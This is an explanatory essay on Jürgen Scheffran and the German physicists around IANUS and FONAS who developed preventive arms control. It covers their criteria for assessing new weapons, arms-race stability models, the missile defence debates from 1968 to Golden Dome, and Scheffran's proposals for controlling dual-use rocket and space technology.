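# Jürgen Scheffran and preventive arms control for new military technologies

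## What is preventive arms control, and what part did Scheffran have in it?

Preventive arms control means examining a military technology before armed forces introduce it, and agreeing on limits early if it would make war more likely or more destructive. In Germany, the idea took shape during the 1990s among a small community of natural scientists working on disarmament. They included Jürgen Scheffran, a physicist by training who is now emeritus professor of integrative geography at the University of Hamburg. He developed the idea with three other physicists, Jürgen Altmann, Wolfgang Liebert and Götz Neuneck, and they wrote much of their work jointly. One problem for early control is that research at that stage can usually serve civilian as well as military purposes, and Scheffran's own contribution is clearest on this problem.

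### The security dilemma and the aims of arms control

A government can license a dangerous civilian machine, inspect the plant that runs it and prosecute an owner who breaks the rules, but no one can do this to states. Altmann (2026) starts from this difference in *Military technology assessment and preventive arms control*. States have no higher authority to protect them, so they keep armed forces. Each state arms for its own defence, its neighbours see a growing threat and arm in turn, and all of them end up less secure. Altmann calls this the security dilemma, a term from a 1950 article by the political scientist John Herz.

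Missile defence is the standard example. In 1968 the American physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe explained in *Scientific American* that interceptors could not protect a country from nuclear missiles, and that deploying them would lead both the United States and the Soviet Union to add offensive missiles. A missile defence looks harmless to the state that builds it, but its rival sees a threat to its own ability to retaliate, and the obvious response is to add warheads. In 1970 the physicist Herbert York wrote that American military power had been rising steadily while American security fell, and that the same was happening in the Soviet Union.

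Arms control is the mutual limitation of weapons and forces. It has three aims: to avoid war (above all nuclear war), to limit the damage if war occurs, and to save money. These aims can conflict. A small missile force that an enemy could wipe out in a surprise attack is cheap, but it creates a temptation to strike first in a crisis. Altmann therefore puts avoiding war first. Reinhold and Reuter (2024) list limits and reductions, disarmament down to zero, and bans on particular weapons as instruments of arms control.

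States enter arms control agreements voluntarily, and they are unlikely to rely on them unless they can find out whether the others are cheating. The parties therefore need verification, which they can carry out from outside, for instance by satellite, or by sending inspectors to the sites. Both methods conflict with military secrecy. The agreed limits also conflict with every general staff's wish to win if war comes.

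Checking is even harder when a technology has dual use, meaning it can serve both civilian and military purposes. Scheffran's list of such technologies, in a short paper for the conference proceedings *Science Peace Security '19*, edited by Reuter, Altmann and colleagues (2019), runs from semiconductors and lasers to nuclear, biological, space and computer technology. It is harder for an inspector to tell what a laser laboratory's work is for than to count tanks.

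### What "preventive" adds

In *Präventive Rüstungskontrolle bei Neuen Technologien*, a study for the German parliament, Petermann, Socher and Wennrich (1997) found that classical arms control negotiations had usually lagged behind weapons programmes during the Cold War. Governments agreed on a ceiling for one system and then turned to systems that the ceiling did not cover. In their 1972 agreements, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences strictly and long-range missiles moderately, but left each other free to put several independently aimed warheads on a single missile.

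Petermann and colleagues wanted arms control to give research and development as much weight as it had so far given finished weapons. Governments would judge a technology politically while scientists were still working on it, and would use the time gained to raise the problem at home and abroad. The study also took an economic argument from Olaf Feldmann, a Free Democrat who followed the project for the parliament's disarmament subcommittee, that nobody has to disarm weapons that were never produced.

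Altmann applies the term "preventive arms control" to technologies and systems that armed forces have not yet introduced. Dickow and Hansel, security researchers from outside Scheffran's circle, are stricter. They think the best time to act is during research and development, and the latest acceptable time is before procurement and deployment. Their view has some merit, since factories and careers already depend on a weapon by the time an army has ordered it. But the overlap between civilian and military technology complicates early control. Petermann and colleagues found nearly all civilian technologies militarily relevant, and judged it extremely difficult in many cases to determine when and where civilian and military development diverge.

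States have nevertheless agreed to limits of this kind. Altmann names the following treaties as ones that contain preventive elements.

| Agreement | Year | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | 1959 | Military bases and weapons tests in Antarctica |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1967 | Weapons of mass destruction in orbit |
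| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | The spread of nuclear weapons to further states |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | Biological weapons, from development onwards |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (ended 2002) | 1972 | Nationwide missile defence in the United States and the Soviet Union |
| Environmental Modification Convention | 1977 | Hostile manipulation of the environment |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 | Chemical weapons, from development onwards |
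| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons | 1995 | The use of lasers designed to blind people permanently |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 1996 | All nuclear test explosions |

These treaties are only partly preventive. Chemical weapons had long existed by 1993, but the convention of that year also bans their development, so a new one is illegal before it is produced. The ban on biological weapons covers development too. The test bans work indirectly, by making it hard for states to try out new warhead designs. The protocol on blinding lasers comes closest to pure preventive arms control, because governments agreed on it before such weapons had become standard equipment in any army. Petermann and colleagues concluded that early control is possible and that states have practised it, mainly on weapons of mass destruction, but only occasionally, mostly in inadequate form, and without a strategy.

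### From the missile protests to IANUS and FONAS

West German physicists took a public stand on weapons long before they did research on them. In 1957, eighteen leading nuclear physicists signed the Göttingen Declaration, a letter opposing nuclear arms for the Federal Republic. Arms control research groups formed at major US universities in the 1960s. Germany had a research centre on global issues under the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, but the country's first small working groups in the field formed only in the 1980s, according to *Interdisciplinary Contributions to Natural Science/Technical Peace Research* (Reuter, Altmann and colleagues, 2020).

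The dispute over intermediate-range nuclear missiles in Europe brought large protests and drew some scientists into the peace movement. A few physicists among them wanted to turn from protest to research, and in 1984 they found a sponsor in the Volkswagen Foundation. Altmann's *Germany*, a brief history of disarmament research in the country's physics departments, describes how the foundation first paid for fellowships and one-person projects and then, from 1988, for three groups. The Bochum group developed acoustic, seismic and magnetic sensors that could verify limits on tanks and aircraft. The Hamburg group worked on the automatic analysis of overhead images and on models of military stability. The third group was IANUS, the Interdisciplinary Research Group in Science, Technology and Security at Darmstadt, where Scheffran spent the 1990s.

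Of the three groups, IANUS had the widest mix of disciplines, with biologists, economists and ethicists working alongside physicists and mathematicians. Four professors of physics, biology, economics and mathematics started it, and in the early 1990s it became a central institution of the university. The acronym also refers to the Roman god Janus, whose two heads look in opposite directions. TU Darmstadt's *History of IANUS* explains that the gate of his temple in Rome stood open in war and closed in peace. Only IANUS obtained continuous funding from university and state, and Altmann describes even that as limited. It received the Göttingen Peace Prize in 2000.

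The groups had been cooperating informally before they founded the Research Association Science, Disarmament and International Security (FONAS) in 1996, at the German Physical Society's centre in Bad Honnef near Bonn. FONAS briefed politicians, ministry staff and journalists in the capital twice a year.

### The Bundestag study and the FONAS project

In spring 1993, the Bundestag's research committee had already asked the parliament's Office of Technology Assessment for a study on criteria for judging new technologies in armament, as the subcommittee on disarmament and arms control had proposed. The request was unusual; by Altmann's count, only five of the office's 188 reports deal with military matters. The office was unsure whether such a study could be done, so it began with a workshop and short expert opinions. It concluded that the project was feasible within methodological and political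 limits, and the Bundestag let the work continue from August 1994.

Seven institutions then wrote expert reports. The advisory board included the Social Democrat Egon Bahr, a retired general from the German Society for Defence Technology and a research manager from Daimler-Benz, so the study had to withstand scrutiny from readers with little inclination to disarm, and its concessions reflect this. Petermann and colleagues accepted that modern forces need modern technology, that firms have a legitimate interest in keeping their research secret, and that allies such as the United States regard technological superiority as central to their security policy. In their view, none of this ruled out preventive arms control in principle.

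All four physicists contributed to the study. Scheffran, Liebert and three others wrote the first of two IANUS reports, a 1994 survey of research and technology relevant to armament. Liebert and Martin Kalinowski wrote the second, on method. Neuneck co-wrote two reports for the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, and Altmann commented at length on the draft of the final text.

After the federal election of 1998, the new research minister restored federal funds for peace research, which the previous government had cut to zero. Five projects on preventive arms control from the FONAS community were among the first to receive money. In a joint research project, the five groups worked out a common set of steps and criteria for assessing any new military technology and applied it to individual cases. They published first results in 2001 in the journal *Wissenschaft und Frieden*. The federal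 projects lasted little more than a year, and from 2002 researchers had to apply to a new foundation with a smaller budget.

### Scheffran's path and the 1998 chapter

Scheffran took his doctorate in physics at Marburg in 1989 (IFSH, *Prof. Dr. Jürgen Scheffran*). Throughout the 1990s he worked at IANUS and in the mathematics department at Darmstadt. He moved to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in 2001, was a visiting professor in Paris in 2003 and then joined the arms control programme of the University of Illinois (AGCI, *Jurgen Scheffran*). Since 2009 he has chaired the research group on climate change and security in Hamburg (Toda Peace Institute, *Jürgen Scheffran*). Most of his later publications are about climate and conflict, but he has kept returning to his earlier subject, most recently in *Militarisierung von Wissenschaft und Forschung* (Brosius, Ossenkopf-Okada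 and Scheffran, 2026), a policy paper on the demand that German universities direct more of their research towards military goals.

His early writing on arms control is largely collaborative. In 1991 he and Neuneck published an article on missiles in the Gulf, which is listed in IFSH's yearbook for that year. In 1994 he edited *Die Janusköpfigkeit von Forschung und Technik* ("The Janus face of research and technology") with Liebert and Rainer Rilling, a book on how science can serve both civilian and military purposes. The text that links him most directly to preventive arms control is a 1998 chapter he wrote with Altmann, Liebert and Neuneck. The four names are listed alphabetically, so their order doesn't show who contributed what.

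The chapter's title, "Preventive Arms Control as a Prerequisite for Conversion of Military-Related R&D", is also its thesis. Conversion means moving laboratories, staff and budgets from weapons work to civilian work, which several governments were considering after the Cold War. The chapter appeared in *Conversion of Military R&D* (1998), edited by Judith Reppy and others, where senior scientists from American and Russian nuclear weapons laboratories also debated the future of those laboratories. The four Germans wrote a second chapter for the book, on dual use and conversion in Germany.

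The security dilemma is one reason why arms control should come first. A government that turns its weapons laboratories over to medicine or energy research while its rivals carry on has to fear falling behind, so it will keep some of them running or stand ready to reopen them. An agreement that also binds the rivals removes much of that fear. Dual use is another reason, because a laboratory can change its sponsor and still produce what a weapons designer needs. Calling research civilian does little to keep it from serving weapons development unless states have agreed on what may come out of it. Scheffran's later account of the period, in his 2019 paper, fits this. He writes that when money was scarce and public acceptance low, armed forces drew on commercial research and saved development costs, and the boundary between civilian and military technology eroded. The advocates of conversion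 had hoped for a different outcome.

"Prerequisite" may be too strong a word. Laboratories that depend on weapons contracts have good reason to oppose limits, so some conversion may have to happen before a government will accept preventive arms control. Petermann and colleagues also warned that preventive arms control would lack a foundation without transparency and confidence-building between states. One modest option they put forward was an international register to which governments would voluntarily report the arms research they finance above a certain threshold, at first without verification.

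## How is a new weapon technology assessed before it is deployed?

A government that knew about every foreign weapons laboratory would still have to decide which projects to worry about. Armed forces regularly assess new technologies to increase their country's fighting strength, and think tanks such as RAND have helped them since 1945. In military technology assessment, as Altmann describes it, researchers study the same technologies to avoid war or limit its harm. Both groups use the same physics and sometimes reach the same conclusion. For example, a general who relies on nuclear deterrence also has reasons to dislike a weapon that tempts someone to fire first.

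### From the physics to a proposal for limits

Altmann's procedure has four steps. Blinding lasers, the subject of the 1995 protocol, make a convenient illustration.

The first step is to assess scientifically and technically what properties the weapon would have, how its effect would travel, and what it would do to a target. For example, the eye focuses visible laser light onto the retina, so a beam far too weak to damage metal can destroy a person's sight.

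In the second step, the assessor considers the weapon's military use, including probable targets, unusual uses and collateral damage. For example, a laser meant to dazzle a tank's sensors can also blind the gunner behind the sight, and soldiers could aim it at infantry or pilots.

The third step is to judge the consequences against a list of criteria. Permanent blinding raises an obvious problem under humanitarian law. An arms race was also beginning. Petermann, Socher and Wennrich (1996) traced it with the help of the IANUS report in *Kontrollkriterien für die Bewertung und Entscheidung bezüglich neuer Technologien im Rüstungsbereich*, the original version of the Bundestag study. The United States had already developed and tested blinding weapons, which could prompt other countries to start programmes. Engineers were developing filters against particular frequencies, as well as lasers with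 several frequencies to get past them.

A negative result on a single criterion is enough to start the fourth step, the search for possible limits and ways to verify them. In the lecture slides *New Military Technology, International Security and Preventive Arms Control*, Altmann (2017) adds that the assessor should choose the stage at which a limit applies, consider legitimate uses and look at confidence-building measures. For example, armies also use lasers to measure distances, and the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons does not ban rangefinders. Ideally, governments then take up the proposed limits and negotiate a treaty.

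Requiring only one negative result sets a low threshold. Almost any improved weapon provokes some countermeasure, so a strict assessor would reach the fourth step nearly every time. Altmann's first look at newer fields, including hypersonic missiles, synthetic biology, military artificial intelligence and quantum technology, suggests problems in all of them. The rule reasonably makes researchers look for limits, but it doesn't help them decide which weapon to deal with first.

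### The criteria

Altmann's 2017 list follows the tradition of the FONAS project and has nine criteria in three groups. Petermann and colleagues used six dimensions. The two lists overlap on five points.

| Group | Altmann's criterion | Dimension in the Bundestag study |
|---|---|---|
| Arms control and law | No danger to existing or intended arms control and disarmament treaties | Danger to treaties and to confidence-building |
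| Arms control and law | Respect for humanitarian law | Humanitarian law of war |
| Arms control and law | No usefulness for weapons of mass destruction | None of its own |
| Stability | No destabilisation of the military situation | Danger to stability |
| Stability | No arms race | New qualitative arms race |
| Stability | No proliferation, either to further states or within states that already have the technology | Proliferation |
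| People, environment and society | No danger to people, the environment or sustainable development | None |
| People, environment and society | No danger to the development of social and political systems | None |
| People, environment and society | No danger to the infrastructure of society | None |
| (not a criterion) | | Dual-use aspects of research and development |

A project can fail the treaty criterion without breaking any treaty. Petermann and colleagues give the example of a new research reactor designed for highly enriched uranium, which is usable in bombs, while reactors around the world were converting to safer fuel. Other countries could see such a reactor as a breach of the spirit of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and as a precedent for less reliable governments. Armies can also use better technology to make up for agreed cuts in troops and tanks. In a "qualitative" arms race,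 rivals compete to improve their weapons instead of building more of them, as with armour and armour-piercing shells, or stealth aircraft and the sensors that detect them.

The lists differ most on society and on dual use. The Bundestag study has no dimension for social harm, though it does warn that a technological arms race would drain money from the new democracies of Eastern Europe. It treats dual use as a dimension of assessment, while Altmann leaves civilian uses to the fourth step, when he considers how far a limit would have to cover them. His arrangement seems better, because a technology's civilian usefulness strongly affects how hard it will be to control but has little bearing on how dangerous the weapon is.

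Petermann and colleagues saw the dimensions on their list only as a way to organise an argument, and expected politicians to weigh them against security, research and industrial policy. A ministry could therefore accept every warning in an assessment and still order the weapon.

### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

A weapon can fail two of the criteria, crisis stability and arms-race stability, even if its owner intends no attack. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis, and arms-race stability means that neither side is driven to answer the other's weapons with more or better ones. According to Petermann and colleagues, new technology endangers stability above all when it shortens warning times, gives an attacker a real or apparent advantage, or lets forces locate targets in real time. The move from bombers to ballistic missiles, for example,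 cut the flight time of a nuclear attack from hours to between 10 and 35 minutes.

An invented example shows how a purely defensive system can do the same kind of damage. Countries A and B have 1,000 nuclear warheads each. If either strikes first with its whole force, it destroys 900 of the other's warheads and leaves 100 for retaliation. A now builds a defence that can stop 80 warheads. These are the numbers that would reach A:

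| | A has no defence | A can stop 80 |
|---|---|---|
| B strikes first | 1,000 | 920 |
| A strikes first and B retaliates | 100 | 20 |

The defence stops 8% of a full first strike but 80% of the retaliation. Without it, A would suffer ten times as many hits by waiting as by striking first; with it, 46 times as many. B can do the same calculation and has to ask whether the 20 warheads that would get through are enough to deter A. In a crisis, B therefore also comes under pressure to launch before it loses its force, even if neither government wants a war.

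The same numbers show the effect on the arms race. For 100 retaliating warheads to get through again, 180 of B's warheads must survive A's attack. If A builds nothing more, B can achieve this by adding 80 warheads. But if A enlarges its force so that it can still destroy nine in ten of B's warheads, B needs 1,800 in total.

The example leaves out submarines. A country with several hundred warheads hidden at sea can retaliate in strength whatever happens on land, and a small defence changes little. This is why Altmann worries about quantum sensors that might one day find submarines.

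In 1996 Petermann and colleagues thought that the stability criterion still applied to regions with hostile camps, but that it needed a new definition because it had largely lost its function in Europe, a view that now looks mistaken.

### Scheffran's models of the arms race

Scheffran came to this subject through mathematics. The usual starting point is the work of Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist who began writing equations for arms races after the First World War. In his simplest model two states have arms levels x and y, which change over time as follows:

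dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms, a and b measure how strongly the cost of its own arms restrains it, and g and h measure its standing grievances. The system settles at an equilibrium only if ab is greater than kl, meaning that the restraint from costs outweighs the mutual reaction. Otherwise, an increase on one side leads to ever larger increases on both.

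Scheffran's 1989 doctoral thesis, *Strategic Defense, Disarmament and Stability*, modelled arms races mainly in terms of security and costs, under political and technical uncertainty. At Darmstadt he developed the approach further with two mathematicians. *Control and game theoretical treatment of a cost-security model for disarmament* (Jathe, Krabs and Scheffran, 1997) applied control theory, which deals with how to steer a changing system towards a chosen state, and game theory, which deals with choices that depend on what others choose. Scheffran and Markus Jathe had also studied how a related model becomes chaotic, so that a tiny difference at the start leads to a completely different course later. Scheffran later built a general model with many actors and derived conditions under which their interaction becomes unstable and may end in an arms race or war. The framework also allows for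 cooperation and coalitions, and he applied it to the competition between offence and defence.

A model from outside Germany, described in *A Nonlinear Dynamical Model of the Impact of SDI* (Saperstein and Mayer-Kress, 1988), gives more specific results on missile defence. It simulated the effect of the American Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) on the superpowers. Each side had three variables: its intercontinental missiles, its interceptors, and its weapons against the other side's interceptors, such as anti-satellite weapons. The model represented unpredictable human decisions as random fluctuations in the rate of building. For most combinations of assumptions, defences prolonged the offensive arms race. Offensive forces shrank only if each missile carried far fewer warheads than was usual at the time, or if missiles became much less accurate. This fits the invented example, since having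 many accurate warheads on each missile makes a first strike so effective.

The assessment of a missile defence depends on what it protects. A defence of missile silos can strengthen crisis stability, while a defence of cities undermines it. In *A model of defense-protected build-down* (1989), each superpower begins by defending its own missiles, and the two sides then take turns cutting their forces while keeping the deterrence they want. Suppose B has the 80 interceptors instead of A and places them around its missile silos. Only 920 of A's warheads arrive and they destroy about 828 of B's, which leaves B with 172 for retaliation instead of 100. B could then scrap some warheads and be no worse off.

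*Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds to Richardson's arms race models a lag between one side's arming and the other's reaction. When the lag passes certain critical values, a stable equilibrium can give way to repeated swings in armament. If the lag comes from secrecy, openness about research could calm an arms race even between states that don't trust each other.

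These models can show which assumptions an optimistic or pessimistic conclusion depends on, but none of them can forecast a real conflict. Richardson-type equations did poorly when economists tested them on event data from the 1998–2000 war between Ethiopia and Eritrea.

### Where a limit can be checked

Once an assessor has found a danger, the fourth step depends heavily on timing. Altmann's 2017 lecture divides a weapon's life into research, development, testing, acquisition, use, modernisation and retirement, and a preventive limit has to take effect before acquisition. Scheffran (2001), in *Moving Beyond Missile Defence*, worked out how well outsiders could check a limit on ballistic missiles at each stage.

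Limiting research and development would stop a new missile at the earliest stage, but inspectors would need such wide access that they would probably interfere with legitimate civilian work. The Biological Weapons Convention bans development but has no inspection system. In 1972, governments thought they could do without one because an attacker's own troops might catch the disease. An attempt to add one failed in 2001.

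Flight tests are much easier to check, and Scheffran considered a ban on them rather easy to verify. Early-warning satellites and radars detect a launch, and receivers on the ground or in space pick up the signals that a test missile sends to its operators. Once a state has tested a design successfully, it can break out of an agreement quickly, so a ban on deployment needs stricter controls. Inspectors can watch the gates and perimeter of an assembly plant without going inside, as they did under the American-Soviet missile treaties. They have a good chance of finding missiles in the open or in silos, but a smaller chance of finding hidden ones. A ban on use alone needs no inspectors in peacetime, but no one can detect a violation until the weapon has been fired.

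Testing is the best stage to limit a weapon that has to fly or explode before anyone can rely on it. This advantage largely disappears when engineers can do most of their testing on a computer or in a closed hall. Limits can also apply to performance. In the same paper, Scheffran recalled John Pike's 1980s proposals to cap the altitude and speed of interceptors in tests, the brightness of lasers and the size of mirrors.

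Designers can make later checks easier. The Friedensgutachten (2026), a German peace report, recommends that the nuclear industry consider safeguards while new reactor types are still in development. Safeguards are the measures inspectors use to detect the diversion of nuclear material.

### Missile defence, from 1968 to 2026

Scientists have practised this kind of assessment longest on missile defence. Garwin and Bethe carried out the first two steps publicly in their 1968 critique. They argued that an attacker could add decoys and other cheap countermeasures, and that a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could blind the defender's radars. York added that multiple warheads were inseparable from missile defence. Altmann says such arguments contributed to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972.

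The success was incomplete because the 1972 agreements did not limit multiple warheads, an omission that Petermann and colleagues describe as deliberate. In 1996 they expected the START treaties to correct it for land-based missiles, but START II never entered into force.

Supporters of missile defence object to the treaty itself. The Heritage Foundation's *Strategic Defense* argues that it was meant to keep both countries from defending themselves in any meaningful way, and that arms controllers had quietly given up the aim of limiting damage in a war. This objection has some merit. Altmann puts avoiding war ahead of limiting damage, but anyone who thinks nuclear war may come regardless will rank them differently.

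The National Institute for Public Policy's *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (2021) disputes the idea that American weapons programmes drive those of rivals, and includes chapters on the decision to forgo missile defences and on SDI. The 1970s offer some support for this view, since the American and Soviet arsenals both grew while defences stayed small. On the other side, President Putin presented several new nuclear delivery systems in 2018 as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. His statement is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because governments like to describe their own weapons as responses to those of others.

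The technical side of the critique has held up better. In 1983 President Reagan proposed SDI, which was to destroy missiles with beam weapons in space. Four years later a large study by the American Physical Society found that crucial components would have to improve by several orders of magnitude. It also warned that weapons in space would threaten satellites, including each other. The study and reports by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment appeared before anyone had built the system, early enough to help turn the programme away from beam weapons and from the goal of protecting the whole country.

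Work on smaller defences continued, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. In 2001, Scheffran had argued that combining fewer nuclear weapons with more defences would create great uncertainty, a concern familiar from his models, and that even Washington might lose control of the situation. He also predicted that President George W. Bush would have no working missile defence to deploy while in office. The United States installed the first interceptors in Alaska in 2004, though critics doubted that they worked. Scheffran returned to the subject in *Beyond Missile Defense* (Lichterman, Mian and colleagues, 2002), a briefing for a meeting on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

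In 2025 President Trump revived the goal of defending the whole United States against all kinds of missiles, in a programme now known as Golden Dome. Altmann names Israel's apparent success against Iranian missiles in 2024 as a motive. Independent experts estimate that Israel stopped 80 to 85% of them. That is a good result against conventional explosives, but at the same rate 15 to 20 of every 100 nuclear warheads would get through. In a 2025 study, the American Physical Society was sceptical even about defence against North Korea's intercontinental missiles, and the physicists Steve Fetter and David Wright concluded that complete protection is not credible.

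Altmann wrote in 2026 that the basic situation was the same as forty or sixty years earlier. He also pointed to a contradiction in Trump's order, which promises that American missiles will always be able to retaliate, and so to get through any Russian or Chinese defence. Russia and China want the same assurance for their own missiles and will do what they can to keep it.

### Too early or too late

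Missile defence may be an unusually easy case. Technology assessors have long known of a dilemma, often named after the British scholar David Collingridge. Early on, they know too little about what a technology will be able to do. By the time they know more, engineers have ruled out alternatives, governments have spent a great deal of money, and the project is hard to redirect.

Petermann and colleagues accept this and add other difficulties. Missile accuracy improved in small steps, none of them alarming, until missiles could destroy hardened silos. The purpose of research can also change, as it did with the neutron bomb, which began as a search for a missile defence warhead. The modern cruise missile became possible only when engineers combined miniature electronics, a new method of terrain navigation and better engines, which had developed separately.

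They reply that assessors should examine a technology when it is clear enough for an informed opinion but still open to change. For complex weapons, they favour the phases from the first concept of the system to the integration of its parts. The right moment differs from case to case, so someone has to monitor science and technology continuously. They add that early estimates can often provide useful information about a weapon's characteristics, which later research and testing will refine.

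The record on missile defence supports them up to a point. Garwin and Bethe did not need the final design of an interceptor, because their argument rested on physics and on the relative cost of attack and defence, and neither has changed much since. The 1987 study could compare what lasers could do with what the plan required. But both cases involved a large military programme with a declared purpose. An assessor trying to foresee the cruise missile from its component technologies would have found, among other things, a trend towards smaller electronics, which civilian industry wanted as much as the armed forces did.

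## How does Scheffran propose to handle technology that is both civilian and military?

Scheffran proposes to find the points where civilian and military development divide and to set limits there. The approach addresses problems like that of smaller electronics, which helped make the modern cruise missile possible but which no government would have given up for arms control. He worked on the idea at IANUS in the early 1990s and has returned to it in several short texts, with rockets and satellites as his main example.

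### From spin-off to spin-in

In his paper for the 2019 proceedings edited by Reuter and colleagues, Scheffran thinks that the civilian by-products of military research, or spin-offs, were smaller than people expected, although its defenders have often said that it drives civilian progress. He uses the term "spin-in" for the opposite movement, the armed forces' growing use of commercial technology after the Cold War. The drawback for the armed forces is that commercial products are not designed for combat and rivals can buy the same ones.

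An arms control agreement that covers only weapons laboratories misses much of the research that armies now use. Scheffran therefore wants political and legal limits to begin in the early phases of research and development. But by his own account of missile verification in 2001, inspectors would interfere most with legitimate civilian work at that stage, so he needs a way to single out the few parts of research that matter for arms control.

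### Ambivalence analysis

Scheffran calls the double character of science its ambivalence. *Die Janusköpfigkeit von Forschung und Technik*, the 1994 book he edited with Liebert and Rilling, criticized governments for systematically exploiting this ambivalence without being open about it. It proposed clarifying the differences between civilian and military work and revealing the social and international conditions under which people decide about research. In 1993, an IANUS memorandum with the same title had already proposed controls on military innovation and a new direction for research policy.

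Ambivalence analysis turns this demand into a method. Scheffran outlined it in 2019 and again, in nearly the same words, in his section of *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a forum of scientists, many of them physicists. Both outlines are only a few sentences long. Research reactors are not his example, but they show how the method could work:

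1. Find the nodes, meaning the points in research and development where a civilian and a military path can separate. A research reactor supplies neutrons for physics and medicine, and the choice of its fuel is one such point.
2. Separate the paths by a concrete technical parameter, as export control lists do. For uranium the usual line is an enrichment of 20%. Below it the material is unsuitable for a practical bomb, and weapons designers prefer about 90%.
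3. Disclose how the decision comes about: who pays for the reactor, who chose the fuel, and how other countries are likely to read the choice.
4. Look for an alternative with less military relevance and more civilian benefit. Scheffran adds this because people who defend a doubtful project usually point to its civilian uses. For many reactors an alternative exists, since engineers have developed denser fuels that work at low enrichment.

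Export control is an awkward model for the second step, because its lists mostly separate goods by capability, not purpose. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 arrangement among supplier states, applies its strictest rules to any rocket that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres, including satellite launchers. A technical limit works well if civilian users can manage without exceeding it, as most reactor operators can, but it restricts civilian and military users equally if both want the same performance.

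### Shield or share

Scheffran's 2019 paper proposes restraining only the most dangerous technologies and cooperating internationally on the others. Jay Stowsky discussed a similar approach in 2003 under the label "shield or share". States would agree on safeguards for transferring dual-use technology between them, with confidence-building measures to discourage destabilising military use. Scheffran hopes these arrangements would help hostile states build a more cooperative relationship.

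Existing export controls mostly shield technology from other states. During the Cold War, Western states kept a common embargo list against the Eastern bloc. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996, and the main concern shifted to exports from North to South. By 2001 the Missile Technology Control Regime had 33 members, and Scheffran credited it with stopping or delaying some programmes. He also listed its weaknesses: it is not a binding treaty, it has no means of verification, and it does not restrict the missiles its members already own.

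India's experience supports his mixed verdict. *Making Space for Security* (2003), an issue of the journal of UNIDIR, the United Nations disarmament research institute, describes how the United States imposed sanctions in 1992 to obstruct a Russian delivery of rocket technology. Political obstacles delayed India's larger launcher by at least six years, but in 2001 the launcher put its first satellite into geostationary orbit, and India no longer had to buy launches abroad.

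Scheffran writes that where to draw the line between shielding and sharing depends on political attitudes and the security context. This is a considerable concession, because an analyst can show governments where a line could run, but they may still disagree about which technologies belong on the dangerous side. His own texts favour different degrees of control. In 2001 he suggested placing the most critical parts of space launchers under the supervision of an international organisation. In 2026 Brosius and colleagues, including Scheffran, complained that the European Union classes nearly all basic technologies for spaceflight as militarily usable, and urged universities to press for fewer restrictions. The two positions are compatible only if experts can agree on a short list of critical parts.

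### Satellite launchers and ballistic missiles

Rockets are a hard case because satellite launchers and long-range missiles both need powerful engines, several stages and precise guidance to bring a payload to very high speed. Russia has turned SS-25 missiles into commercial launchers, and its Proton launcher began as a missile. According to UNIDIR, Israel's Jericho 2 missile may correspond to the first two stages of its Shavit satellite launcher. Analysts at an American weapons laboratory estimated that a Shavit converted into a missile could have a range of 5,000 kilometres.

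Scheffran looked for differences in how states base, test, guide and fly satellite launchers and missiles, and in the payloads they carry. A satellite launcher can stand on an open pad for days, but an army wants missiles that it can hide and fire quickly. A warhead also has to survive re-entry into the atmosphere, which most satellites don't have to do. Work on re-entry is therefore a useful warning sign of missile development, but not proof, because capsules that bring back astronauts need heat shields too.

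His proposed controls build on these differences. States would announce all space launches and use only agreed launch pads, so a rocket anywhere else would indicate a violation. Before a launch, inspectors could examine the payload from outside with X-rays and neutron detectors, which would protect commercial secrets, and open it only in exceptional cases. Scheffran also drew attention to a 1999 Russian proposal to reward states that gave up their missile programmes completely by helping them with the peaceful use of space.

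In the long run, he wanted an international norm against ballistic missiles that would apply equally to every country. He thought a regime that let countries that already had missiles keep them would be less effective, but he admitted that complete missile disarmament seemed remote.

### A ban on space weapons

In July 1984 Scheffran and three colleagues presented a draft treaty to a conference of scientists in Göttingen. The treaty would have banned anti-satellite weapons, weapons stationed in space, space systems that directly guide nuclear weapons, and crewed military command centres in orbit. In 2003 he and Regina Hagen, who coordinated a network of engineers and scientists against proliferation, used this draft to work out how states could verify such a ban. China and Russia had proposed a treaty the year before but left out verification because they considered it too complicated.

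Almost any spacecraft that can change its orbit can ram another, so inspectors could never confirm that no state has the means to attack a satellite. Hagen and Scheffran therefore proposed checking instead that no one tests or uses such means. States would declare the purpose and orbit of each object and announce manoeuvres in advance, and monitors would only have to investigate deviations. In 2003 more than 8,000 objects larger than 10 centimetres were circling the Earth, and only about 7% of them were working satellites. But radar and telescopes have a clear view of objects in orbit, and every spacecraft can be inspected cheaply on the ground before launch.

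| Possible weapon | What monitors can detect | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvring spacecraft | Its gradual approach to another satellite | It may be coming to make repairs |
| Space mine | The approach of a larger mine | Very small mines, or mines inside ordinary satellites |
| Missile from the ground | Launch, flight path and radio signals | Owners of long-range missiles keep the capability |
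| Missile from an aircraft | Possibly its final approach | As little as ten minutes between release and impact |
| Laser | Heat from realistic tests, and large installations | Missile defence programmes may use the same lasers |

Hagen and Scheffran concluded that a ban would be adequately verifiable only if states also prohibited ballistic missiles, missile defences, nuclear weapons, carrier aircraft and high-energy lasers. The two thought this very unlikely. A realistic treaty would cover specific weapons and leave some risk, which states could reduce by hardening their satellites, keeping replacements ready and setting up keep-out zones around important satellites. They also warned that verification becomes more expensive and less reliable as development advances.

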